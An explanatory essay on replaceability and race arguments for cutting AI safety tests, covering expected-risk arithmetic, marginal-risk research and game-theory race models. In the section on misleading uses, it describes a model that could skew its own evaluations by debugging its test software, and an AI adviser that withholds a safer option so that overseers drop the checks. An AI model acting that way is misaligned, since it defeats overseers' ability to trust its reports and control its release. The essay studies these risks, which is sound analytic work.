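# Replaceability and Race Arguments for Relaxing AI Safety Checks

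## What are replaceability and race arguments?

Replaceability arguments and race arguments are two kinds of argument for loosening the safety checks on artificial intelligence (AI). A replaceability argument is the claim that an act makes no difference because someone else would do it anyway. A race argument is the claim that a developer should loosen a safety check because the delay it causes lets a rival get ahead, with worse results. A developer here is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems. A safety check is any step that can delay, limit or stop a system's training, release or permissions, such as testing, human review or a pause. Both arguments depend on counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if one acts and what would have happened otherwise.

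Suppose a developer has trained a new model and has four weeks of safety testing left before the planned release. The tests so far have found some worrying behaviour. The developer then learns that a rival is close to releasing a model of about the same ability. The developer's overseers, the people with authority to approve, delay or stop what it does, must decide whether to cut the remaining testing. None of them claims that the model is harmless.

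In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, announced that his company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and he called the delay "substantial". According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he explained that the gap between one American AI company and the next is seldom longer than a few months, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A month of testing can therefore change which company releases first, but whether the order of release matters enough to justify skipping the tests is a separate question.

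### The checks and the people who decide on them

Testing before release covers many aspects of a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a public report on the model's abilities and test results, lists tests of the model's safeguards, its honesty and its safety when it carries out tasks on its own. It also describes an alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as its makers intend. That assessment covered sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the model's capacity for sabotage and whether it can tell a test from ordinary use. Anthropic's scaling policy requires further evaluations.

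Some checks begin well before release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds for dangerous ability. A model at the "High" threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must put adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" threshold could open new routes to severe harm, and it also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework.

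The overseers are mostly company insiders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. It can recommend deployment, more evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In the four-week example, the advisory group might recommend finishing the tests and the leadership could overrule it. Leaders do sometimes decide against release. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reported that an OpenAI executive told British MPs the company had scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't refuse enough".

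Law also constrains AI developers, though only to a limited extent. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. However, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) described regulatory approval as minimal or nonexistent for most uses of AI, in contrast to the drug industry. Drug makers compete hard to reach the market first, but regulators reject companies that have not done their safety testing. A drug company therefore has little reason to skip a trial when a rival makes progress, since neither could sell an untested drug. An AI developer sets much of its own testing schedule, so news of a rival's progress can affect whether it skips a test.

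### Three arguments for cutting the tests

A person who wants to cut the four weeks may have any of three claims in mind, and people often slide from one to another within a sentence. Each has its own premises. The replaceability argument is this:

1. If the company finishes its tests, the rival will release an equally dangerous model at about the same time.
2. The rival's release will do about as much harm as the company's early release would have done, and the company's release would add nothing to it.
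3. Finishing the tests therefore prevents no harm, and it costs the company four weeks.
4. So the company should cut the tests.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that one release replaces the other. Two faulty models on the market could do more damage than one, in which case the company's restraint would reduce the damage even though the rival goes ahead. The argument also requires that delay has a downside. Without one, the fact that waiting changed nothing would be no reason to stop waiting.

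In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei stated the underlying belief in its broadest form: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He was explaining why he thinks nobody can stop AI development, which is a much larger matter than one month of tests. In the same passage he proposed denying autocracies the chips they need, so that democracies could spend the time gained building more carefully. A person can consistently believe that AI will arrive whatever any one company does and that a given test is worth the delay. Others reject even the broad belief. In *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, Sharpe pointed to dangerous technologies that societies have declined to deploy, and argued that they could do the same with artificial general intelligence, a system able to do what humans do across all fields.

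A race argument can start from the rival's character. Call it the careless-rival argument:

1. If the company finishes its tests, the rival will get there first.
2. The rival takes less care than the company does.
3. The developer that gets there first has a large influence on how much goes wrong.
4. So cutting the tests leads to less harm than finishing them.

An essay in TIME set out the worry that if a safer lab pauses, the future may rest with a more reckless one, for example a lab in China that makes no effort to avoid large risks. The same speaker will often give both this careless-rival argument and the replaceability argument, but the two rest on conflicting assumptions. The replaceability argument requires the rival to be an equal substitute, so that the company's choice changes nothing. If the rival is more careless, the company's choice changes a great deal. "It will happen anyway,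 and it will be far worse if they do it" is a coherent belief, but only as a race argument, because it concedes that the choice makes a difference.

The careless-rival argument also tends to undermine its own premise. The company is the careful one partly because of the testing it now proposes to drop. If it cuts four weeks of testing this time and four more at the next release, the difference in care between the two firms shrinks, and so does the reason for wanting the company to win.

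The rival response is the change in a competitor's caution that a developer causes by relaxing or keeping a check. The premises above treat the rival's caution as fixed, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claimed that it changes. He described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", by which he meant showing that careful practices are possible and giving competitors a reason to copy them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. As an example, he said that recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Amodei is an interested party describing his own company, but if he is even partly right, an overseer who keeps the four weeks may also gain some caution from the rival.

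The last of the three, the lost-lead argument, is also a race argument, but it does not require the rival to be careless at all:

1. If the company finishes its tests, it may lose its lead.
2. Losing the lead brings a large and lasting loss of money, security or political power.
3. That loss outweighs the harm that the tests could be expected to prevent.
4. So the company should cut the tests.

Governments tend to argue this way. Donald Trump told AI leaders that American developers must not slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On*. Amodei also wrote in his January essay that taking time to build AI carefully is in real tension with the need for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that declining to build AI may hand it to authoritarian powers, but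 that building it too fast is reckless.

The strength of a race argument depends heavily on which rival the speaker means. If the company near release is another American firm, an argument about authoritarian states does not directly apply. If the worry is a foreign state, the size of the lead matters. A four-week test would use up all of a three-week lead but only a small part of a six-month one.

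People disagree about whether losing a lead does lasting damage. The Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that the pioneers of electricity, cars and computers grew rich, but the balance of power between countries stayed about the same and every developed country ended up with the technology. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. According to the post, winning an AI race would matter in two cases. In one, a group that knows how to make powerful AI safe needs to reach a dangerous level of ability before groups that do not. In the other, AI improves itself so fast that a lead of months becomes an overwhelming advantage overnight. Otherwise, a country that falls behind has somewhat worse AI for a while. The post doubted that self-improvement would be so fast. That doubt looks weaker now than the rest of its argument, because Amodei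 and others in the industry report that AI is speeding up the building of its successors, although this is still far from an overnight leap.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, drew a related distinction between people who are racing and a situation that rewards speed. She imagines several cities, each rushing to haul a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies haul in theirs, with nobody sure whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The other cities' effort is no evidence of what the horses hold. Similarly, overseers who learn that a rival is about to release can infer that the rival is in a hurry, but not that hurrying is wise, even for the rival.

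### Why evidence of danger does not answer them

A person can make all three arguments while accepting that the model is dangerous. This sets them apart from more familiar reasons for dropping a check, such as that the danger is small or that the check does no good. If an engineer wants to cut the four weeks because the model is too weak to hurt anyone, a bad test result proves her wrong. If her reason is that the remaining tests never find anything, the overseers can look up what those tests found last time.

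Amodei's view of slowing down shows how new evidence can change claims about usefulness. He wrote in his September essay that pausing AI in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks that worried them. Researchers can learn a lot about those risks from current models, so he now favours a slower pace.

The same bad test result has much less effect on the three arguments for cutting the tests. In the replaceability argument, the danger is present whether the company or its rival makes the release, so it cancels out. In the careless-rival argument, more danger can even strengthen the case for haste, because a reckless developer does more damage with a more dangerous technology. Evidence of danger weighs directly against cutting the tests only in the lost-lead argument, and even there the danger has to be large enough to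 outweigh the harm of losing the lead, which requires comparing numbers. An overseer who answers a race argument by showing again that the model is dangerous may be telling the speaker something they already accept. Useful replies address how close the rival is, how careful it is, and what would change if it arrived first.

An Astral Codex Ten post objects to people who hold both that AI is just another technology, so nobody need worry about controlling it, and that the country must win the AI race, so any delay is unacceptable. The post argues that if AI is like electricity, losing a few months matters little, and if winning matters as much as these people think, then so does the danger. Someone could escape this dilemma by believing that AI will decide wars and also reliably obey its owners. But that is a claim about how AI behaves, and safety tests are one of the main ways to find out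 whether it is true.

### Sound arguments and misleading uses

Overseers increasingly hear such arguments in settings where AI systems do much of the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers credited much of the speed-up to AI, ABC News reported. AI also helps with testing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis of the card, reports that Anthropic disclosed there that it had used the model to debug the software that tested it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own measurements this way.

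Overseers with a few days to decide cannot read every test log, so they or their staff ask an AI system to summarise the results, estimate what four more weeks of testing would find and judge how close the rival is. The system giving this advice may be closely related to the model under test, or may be that model itself. Anthropic now waits fourteen days before using a newly trained model to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

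An argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, regardless of who offers it or why. But an adviser can use a sound argument to mislead. Suppose the rival is two weeks from release, is careless, and would do real damage by releasing first. Then releasing now is better than waiting four weeks, and the careless-rival argument for that conclusion is sound. Suppose the adviser also knows that the model could be released to a small group of customers while the tests continue, but withholds this option to get the tests dropped. The overseers would then correctly believe that releasing now is better than waiting, but wrongly believe that those are their only options.

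Conversely, an honest adviser may pass on a false rumour about the rival's release date in good faith, and the argument built on it fails. Overseers therefore need to judge the argument and the adviser separately, using different evidence. To judge the argument, they need facts about the rival, the model and the tests. To judge the adviser, they need to know what it left out, whether it would have urged the same course had the rival been a year behind, and what it stands to gain if the check is removed. An engineer whose bonus depends on the release date has an interest in cutting the tests, and so might an AI system whose own permissions depend on them. Discovering such an interest is a good reason to check the premises more carefully, but the claim that the rival is two weeks from release may still be true.

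## When does a rival's likely action justify dropping a check?

Suppose the overseers have confirmed that a rival is close to release. They still have to work out whether that is a reason to cut the remaining four weeks of tests. To do so they need to compare the harm they expect if the company finishes the tests with the harm they expect if it does not. The comparison is simplest when the first system released settles the outcome, for example because its owner gains such an advantage that later systems hardly matter. Then:

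expected risk = (1 − q) × own risk + q × rival's risk

The chance that the rival releases first is q. Own risk is the chance that the company's system causes a disaster if the company releases first, and the rival's risk is the chance that the rival's system causes one if the rival releases first. Cutting the tests lowers q because the company releases sooner, but it raises own risk because the company knows less about its system.

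### A worked example

In an invented example, the company's own risk is 2% if it finishes the tests and 6% if it cuts them, and the rival's risk is 10%. Even if the company cuts the tests, the rival has a 20% chance of releasing first, so q is 0.2 and the expected risk is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 10% = 6.8%.

Whether the company should finish the tests depends on how far the delay raises q, the rival's chance of being first, from its starting value of 20%. If q rises to 50%, the expected risk from finishing is 6.0%, and the company should finish. If q rises to 70%, the expected risk is 7.6%, and the company should cut the tests. The break-even point is 60%. Above that, the company should cut the tests even though its tested model is five times safer than its rival's.

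The threshold is this high because cutting the tests adds four points of risk whenever the company comes first, which happens 80% of the time after the cut. That raises the overall risk by 3.2 points. In return, the company avoids the cases in which the delay would have let the rival win, each of which would have added eight points of risk, the difference between 10% and 2%. Cutting therefore has to lower the rival's chance of winning by at least 3.2 ÷ 8, or 40 percentage points.

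For cutting the tests to be safer, the rival also has to be riskier than the company would be without them, not just riskier than the company is with them. If the rival's risk were 6%, no value of q would make cutting the safer choice. If it were 7%, the break-even value of q would be 0.84. The replaceability argument describes the extreme case where the rival's risk is 6% and the rival is certain to be first if the company waits. Both choices then give a 6% risk, so finishing the tests doesn't lower it. But if the rival has even a 10% chance of being late, finishing the tests lowers the risk to 5.6%.

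The lost-lead argument fits the same formula if overseers add the harm of losing the lead to the rival's figure. Suppose they judge that losing to a particular foreign state would be as bad as a further 6% chance of disaster. The rival's figure then rises to 16% and the break-even point falls to about 0.43, which makes the case for haste much stronger. The main difficulty is measuring a political loss and a disaster on the same scale.

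So far the rival's caution has stayed the same whatever the company does. Suppose instead that the rival drops some of its own checks if the company cuts, raising its risk from 10% to 16%, but keeps them otherwise. Cutting then gives a risk of 8.0%, and the break-even point rises to 0.75, so cutting is no longer justified for a company that expects q to reach 0.7. Dropping checks may also let the rival release its model sooner. If that raises q from 0.2 back up to 0.4, cutting gives a risk of 10%, the same as if the company finished its tests and was certain to lose the race. This example covers only one round of response, while game-theoretic models of races also cover later rounds.

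### When both systems can do harm

Often the second release matters too. If the company and the rival both release, and each system can independently cause a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90) = 11.8% when the company finishes its tests and 1 − (0.94 × 0.90) = 15.4% when it does not. The order of release does not affect either figure, so cutting the tests to release first gains nothing.

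| Assumptions (invented figures) | Finish the tests | Cut the tests |
|---|---|---|
| First system settles the outcome; waiting raises q to 0.5 | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| First system settles the outcome; waiting raises q to 0.7 | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| As above, but the rival copies the cut | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both systems can cause a disaster, independently | 11.8% | 15.4% |

Much disagreement about these arguments comes from people assuming different rows of this table. The post *Marginal risk is BS* treats each developer as an additional source of risk. It compares AI with a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that discovering a second, equally careless laboratory would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. A reader replied with a model in which the first system built determines the outcome. Three developers each have an 80% chance of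 building a system able to kill everyone, and each has only a 10% chance of making it safe enough not to. The chance of catastrophe is 89.28% with all three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The post's author accepted the correction, but replied that adding the developers' risks together is more accurate when those risks are small. He also noted that the risks of different projects are correlated, because they use similar technology.

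When both systems are released, the replaceability argument works only if they would fail together. Suppose the company's model would cause a disaster only in circumstances where the rival's model would cause the same one, perhaps because both firms use a training method with the same flaw. The total risk is then 10% whether or not the company finishes its tests. Evidence that the rival's model is dangerous does not by itself show that the two would fail together.

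How far the harms overlap depends on the kind of harm. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the idea that a developer can lower its safeguards to a rival's level without raising total risk. The idea is most plausible for misuse, since a terrorist who can already get help from one model may gain little from a second. But this holds only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gets no extra help from using the two together. Williams and colleagues thought the last condition was unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. The idea is less plausible for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people using such chatbots. And if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second could double the total risk.

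The assumption that the first system settles the outcome may also be wrong. In the comments on *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reader pointed out that a developer whose AI has begun to improve itself might be a million times ahead in ability but only a few months ahead in time. A later developer whose system improves faster would overtake it. The commenter's main exception was a leader that uses its head start to keep others out, for instance by buying up all the chips.

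### Harm brought forward

"It will happen anyway" leaves out when it will happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release enables 40 successful frauds a month and that a rival will release an equivalent model three months later. Suppose also that fraudsters need only one model, so the rival's release adds no frauds. After those three months, the monthly total is the same either way, but the earlier release has caused 120 additional frauds.

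In the same three months, banks can train staff and software companies can fix the flaws that a model would help attackers find. The same attack does less damage once these defences are in place, so an early release can make the harm larger as well as sooner. It also brings forward the model's benefits, and defenders may be among those who use it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, are consistently 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models. If that estimate is right, a leading closed developer that drops a safeguard because equally capable open models will soon be available without it brings the harm forward by half a year or more.

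### Marginal risk

These comparisons try to measure what researchers on AI release call marginal risk. This is a model's counterfactual impact on risk, meaning the difference it makes relative to some baseline, such as a world without the model. Absolute risk, by contrast, is the total risk.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to assess the risk that open-weight models add. The assessor names a specific threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk that already exists without such models and society's existing defences against it. The assessor then looks for evidence that the models increase that risk, asks how easily people could defend against the increase, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses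 incomplete.

In one of their examples, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They made that judgement in early 2024 and expected marginal risk to change as models and defences developed, so it may not hold for current systems. In another example, fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop had existed for decades, but open models let people without any skill make such images of a particular person. A new tool can therefore greatly increase a long-standing harm by making it easier to cause.

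The answer also depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list several, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. A developer can at least test a competitor's existing model. When OpenAI assessed its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it could compare the model with open models already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 performed comparably on a test of practical biological knowledge. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological risk. A race argument usually relies on a model that the rival has not yet released, so no one outside the rival can make that comparison.

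A baseline that includes rivals' models rises as developers release riskier ones. If each new model adds half a point of risk to what is already available, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but ten releases raise the total by five points. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore argued that a company or regulator must first fix a stable level of tolerable risk and measure marginal risk against that. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether the baseline excludes modern AI or includes the riskiest models already available.

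A developer can still reasonably justify a lighter check if its model adds little risk beyond that of models others have already released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends simplified evaluation for open models well below the frontier, since a model that only replicates cheap and widely available abilities adds little risk. It reserves the most intensive testing for models that exceed the best closed ones. But Kapoor and colleagues caution that their own framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits or count what society loses when a developer holds a model back.

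### What a sound argument needs

The arithmetic and the research on marginal risk point to five conditions under which a rival's likely action is a good reason to drop a check:

1. The rival is almost certain to release a comparable system at about the same time, and its release would replace the harm from the company's release, not add to it.
2. The rival is riskier than the company would be after dropping the check.
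3. Keeping the check really costs the company its lead.
4. The rival will not respond by cutting much of its own caution.
5. No cheaper option would protect the lead and keep most of the safety.

Replaceability and lost-lead arguments can hold even if the rival is no riskier. But any of the arguments for cutting the tests can fail if the rival responds with hostility or if another option has smaller downsides.

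Work on career choice has tested the idea of replaceability the longest. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) describes a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. Her replacement would have saved nine, so by taking the job she saves one extra life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful work, arguing that an altruist who becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company makes nobody worse off if her replacement would have caused at least as much pollution.

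Those examples depend on a fixed number of jobs, so if the altruist takes the job, the other applicant cannot have it. A company that releases an AI model does not stop its rival from releasing one as well. The comparison works better where there is only one place to fill, such as a government contract for a single supplier. Even then, MacAskill's defence covers only people who do no more harm than their replacements would. He cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. A company that wins the contract by dropping the tests that made it the safer supplier loses much of that defence.

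Replacement is hard to predict even in the job market. The careers charity 80,000 Hours promoted the replaceability argument in its early days, but apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for presenting a misleadingly simple version. Employers sometimes leave a post empty when their first choice declines. When someone does accept a job, the person who would otherwise have taken it works somewhere else and has an effect there. Todd's *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) had already traced this chain of replacements and argued that comparing oneself only with one's direct substitute is too simple. The replaceability argument shows that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and as 80,000 Hours put it, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm."

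An AI release can set off similar chains of events. A rival that loses first place may hurry its next model, or win customers by offering fewer restrictions. An overseer who considers only the current release's effects can miss most of what the decision changes.

People disagree about how often a check makes a developer lose its lead. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten estimated that proposed American safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replied that money is the wrong measure, because coordinating with evaluators and lawyers slows a whole organisation down. Its author thinks Facebook's legal department, about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 people, slows the business by far more than its share of the workforce. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that safer AI development doesn't necessarily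 mean slower progress, and that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation.

For a single decision, this depends partly on the company's schedule. If the release must wait five weeks for computing capacity anyway, four weeks of tests run during that wait add no delay. If everything else is ready, the tests delay the release by four weeks, and the overseers need to know how much q changes in that time. They have to estimate q separately. Even a delay that is long compared with the gap between the firms can change q very little, if the rival was likely to win, or likely to lose, regardless.

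Speakers most easily leave out the condition that no safer option is available. Suppose the company releases its model to a few hundred vetted customers while the tests continue, with an own risk of 3% and a q of 0.3. The expected risk is then 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 10% = 5.1%, which is lower than the risk from either finishing or cutting the tests in every first-release case above. These figures are also invented, and a limited release might protect the lead less than they assume. But developers do release models in stages. Tse and colleagues describe the launch of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, the company that co-wrote their framework. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

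Overseers can also wait for better information about the rival. If they continue the tests this week, they can still cut the remaining three weeks when the rival announces a release date. Cutting the tests now is harder to undo, and it becomes impossible to undo after an open-weight model's release, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

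## What happens when every developer reasons this way?

So far the rival has followed a fixed plan or reacted only once. But the rival's overseers may have heard that the company is close to release, and may be wondering whether to cut their own tests too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, deals with both decisions at once.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, set out a simple version for RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less effort to reduce risk. The country that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's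 chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

The same model fits two companies deciding whether to cut their safety checks. Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2. A company that keeps its checks has a 25% chance of beating one that cuts them, and the added danger counts as a loss of 1. Each pair below lists the company's payoff, then its rival's.

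| | Rival keeps its checks | Rival cuts its checks |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its checks | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Company cuts its checks | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If the rival keeps its checks, the company gets 7 by cutting and 6 by keeping. If the rival cuts, the company gets 5 by cutting and 3 by keeping. Cutting is better for the company either way, and the same is true for the rival. So both cut and end up with 5 each, when they could have had 6 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies have reasoned correctly about their own interests, so better reasoning will not change the outcome. They need something that changes the payoffs, such as a law that penalises cutting.

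This result depends on the danger being fairly small. If the cost c rises to 3, a company that cuts its checks while its rival is careful gets 5, less than the 6 it would get by keeping them. If the rival cuts, the company still does better to cut too, because it gets 3 instead of 1. Each company now does best by matching the other, which makes this a coordination game. In the RAND model, the game changes when c exceeds the expected gain from accelerating while the other side does not. That gain is (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is 0.25 × 8 = 2 with these figures.

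Abraham and colleagues assume the same harm whether one country accelerates or both do. This resembles the replaceability argument's premise that a company's own care prevents no harm once its rival has cut its tests. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerated programmes were more dangerous than one. Suppose each company that cuts its checks adds 3 to the shared harm. If both cut, each gets 0, but a company that keeps its checks against a reckless rival gets 1. The company should then keep its checks whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this a harmony game. It fits cases where winning is so dangerous that nobody gains by hurrying, as in the version of Grace's example where every wooden horse is full of soldiers.

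| Shared cost of cutting | Both keep | Only the company cuts | Only the rival cuts | Both cut | Company's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if anyone cuts (prisoner's dilemma) | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | Cut |
| 3 if anyone cuts (coordination game) | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Copy the rival |
| 3 for each company that cuts (harmony game) | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Keep |

An overseer who wants both companies to stay careful therefore needs to know which game they are in. A binding rule would help in a prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, each company may only need to prove to the other that its tests are still running. In a harmony game, each company should keep its checks even without assurance from its rival.

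### How dangerous does AI have to be?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, tries to work out which game describes building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A side that builds it alone gains W with probability 1 − p and suffers a disaster of size D with probability p. If nobody builds it, nothing changes. Building alone is therefore worthwhile only if (1 − p) × W is greater than p × D, or equivalently, if p is below W ÷ (W + D).

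The limit is 50% if disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, 10% if it would be nine times as bad, and 1% if it would be ninety-nine times as bad. Above the limit, the game is a stag hunt, a coordination game named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of disaster at 10% or more. If they also think disaster would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good, they should prefer a world where everyone holds back.

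A reader commenting on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that individual leaders may value winning far more than this. A person who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. That would raise W and make a prisoner's dilemma more likely.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about states. People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it raises the risks of great-power war, loss of control of the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is in each side's interest.

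### Racing to the Precipice

A payoff table treats caution as all or nothing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose how careful to be. Their model has four steps:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
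4. The AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

Suppose a company with a capability of 1.4 chooses a safety level of 0.9 and scores 0.5. A rival with a capability of 1.1 chooses a safety level of 0.4 and scores 0.7. The less capable company wins, and there is a 60% chance of disaster.

A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When another team succeeds, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team therefore doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. People who make the lost-lead argument are in effect claiming that e is high. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so a team gains little by skimping on safety when µ is large.

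Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach one gradually, as each lowers its safety a little in response to the others' last reduction.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But if the team would have won anyway, its AI is now slightly more likely to fail, which lowers the team's expected payoff by ε ÷ n when there are n teams. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = µ ÷ (e × n). With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If µ is instead 2 or more, both take full precautions.

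The model also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With µ set to 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take larger risks than strong ones. The winner is usually strong, which limits the danger. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and the enmity is 1, meaning the follower gains nothing if the leader succeeds. The follower will then accept almost any risk to win. The leader therefore lowers its own safety to 0.3, the point at which the follower could not overtake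 it even by dropping every precaution, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

A race argument usually starts with news that a rival is close behind. In this model, that news is what makes the leader reckless.

When skill matters little (low µ) and enmity (e) is low, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if each team knows both capabilities and 78% if it knows only its own. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it if µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

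### Luck, laggards and repeated races

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model, the leader's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.5, the leader wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 99% of the time if m is 10. As m increases, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%, as in the older model.

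When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, but those that are close cut their safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information about capabilities is safer than private information unless small leads are highly decisive. They expect small leads to be highly decisive when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, because developers then know how effort turns into results. Much of AI development fits that description, which is a reason to worry about close races, although an unexpected discovery could still change who is ahead.

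They also cite the Second World War, when the American government did not know how far Germany had got with an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he would have "done nothing for the bomb". Better information about Germany's progress would have removed his reason for haste.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines how the second-place competitor behaves. In its model, states learn more about a technology over time and can deploy it now or wait until deployment is safer. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard gambles on deploying early, because that is its best chance of winning. In that situation, the shared danger falls if the laggard catches up. A company that drops its tests to stay just ahead of such a rival may therefore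 keep the rival in the position where it is most willing to gamble.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a risky technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk, because states may then deploy it when they would otherwise have chosen a less powerful version. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the risk.

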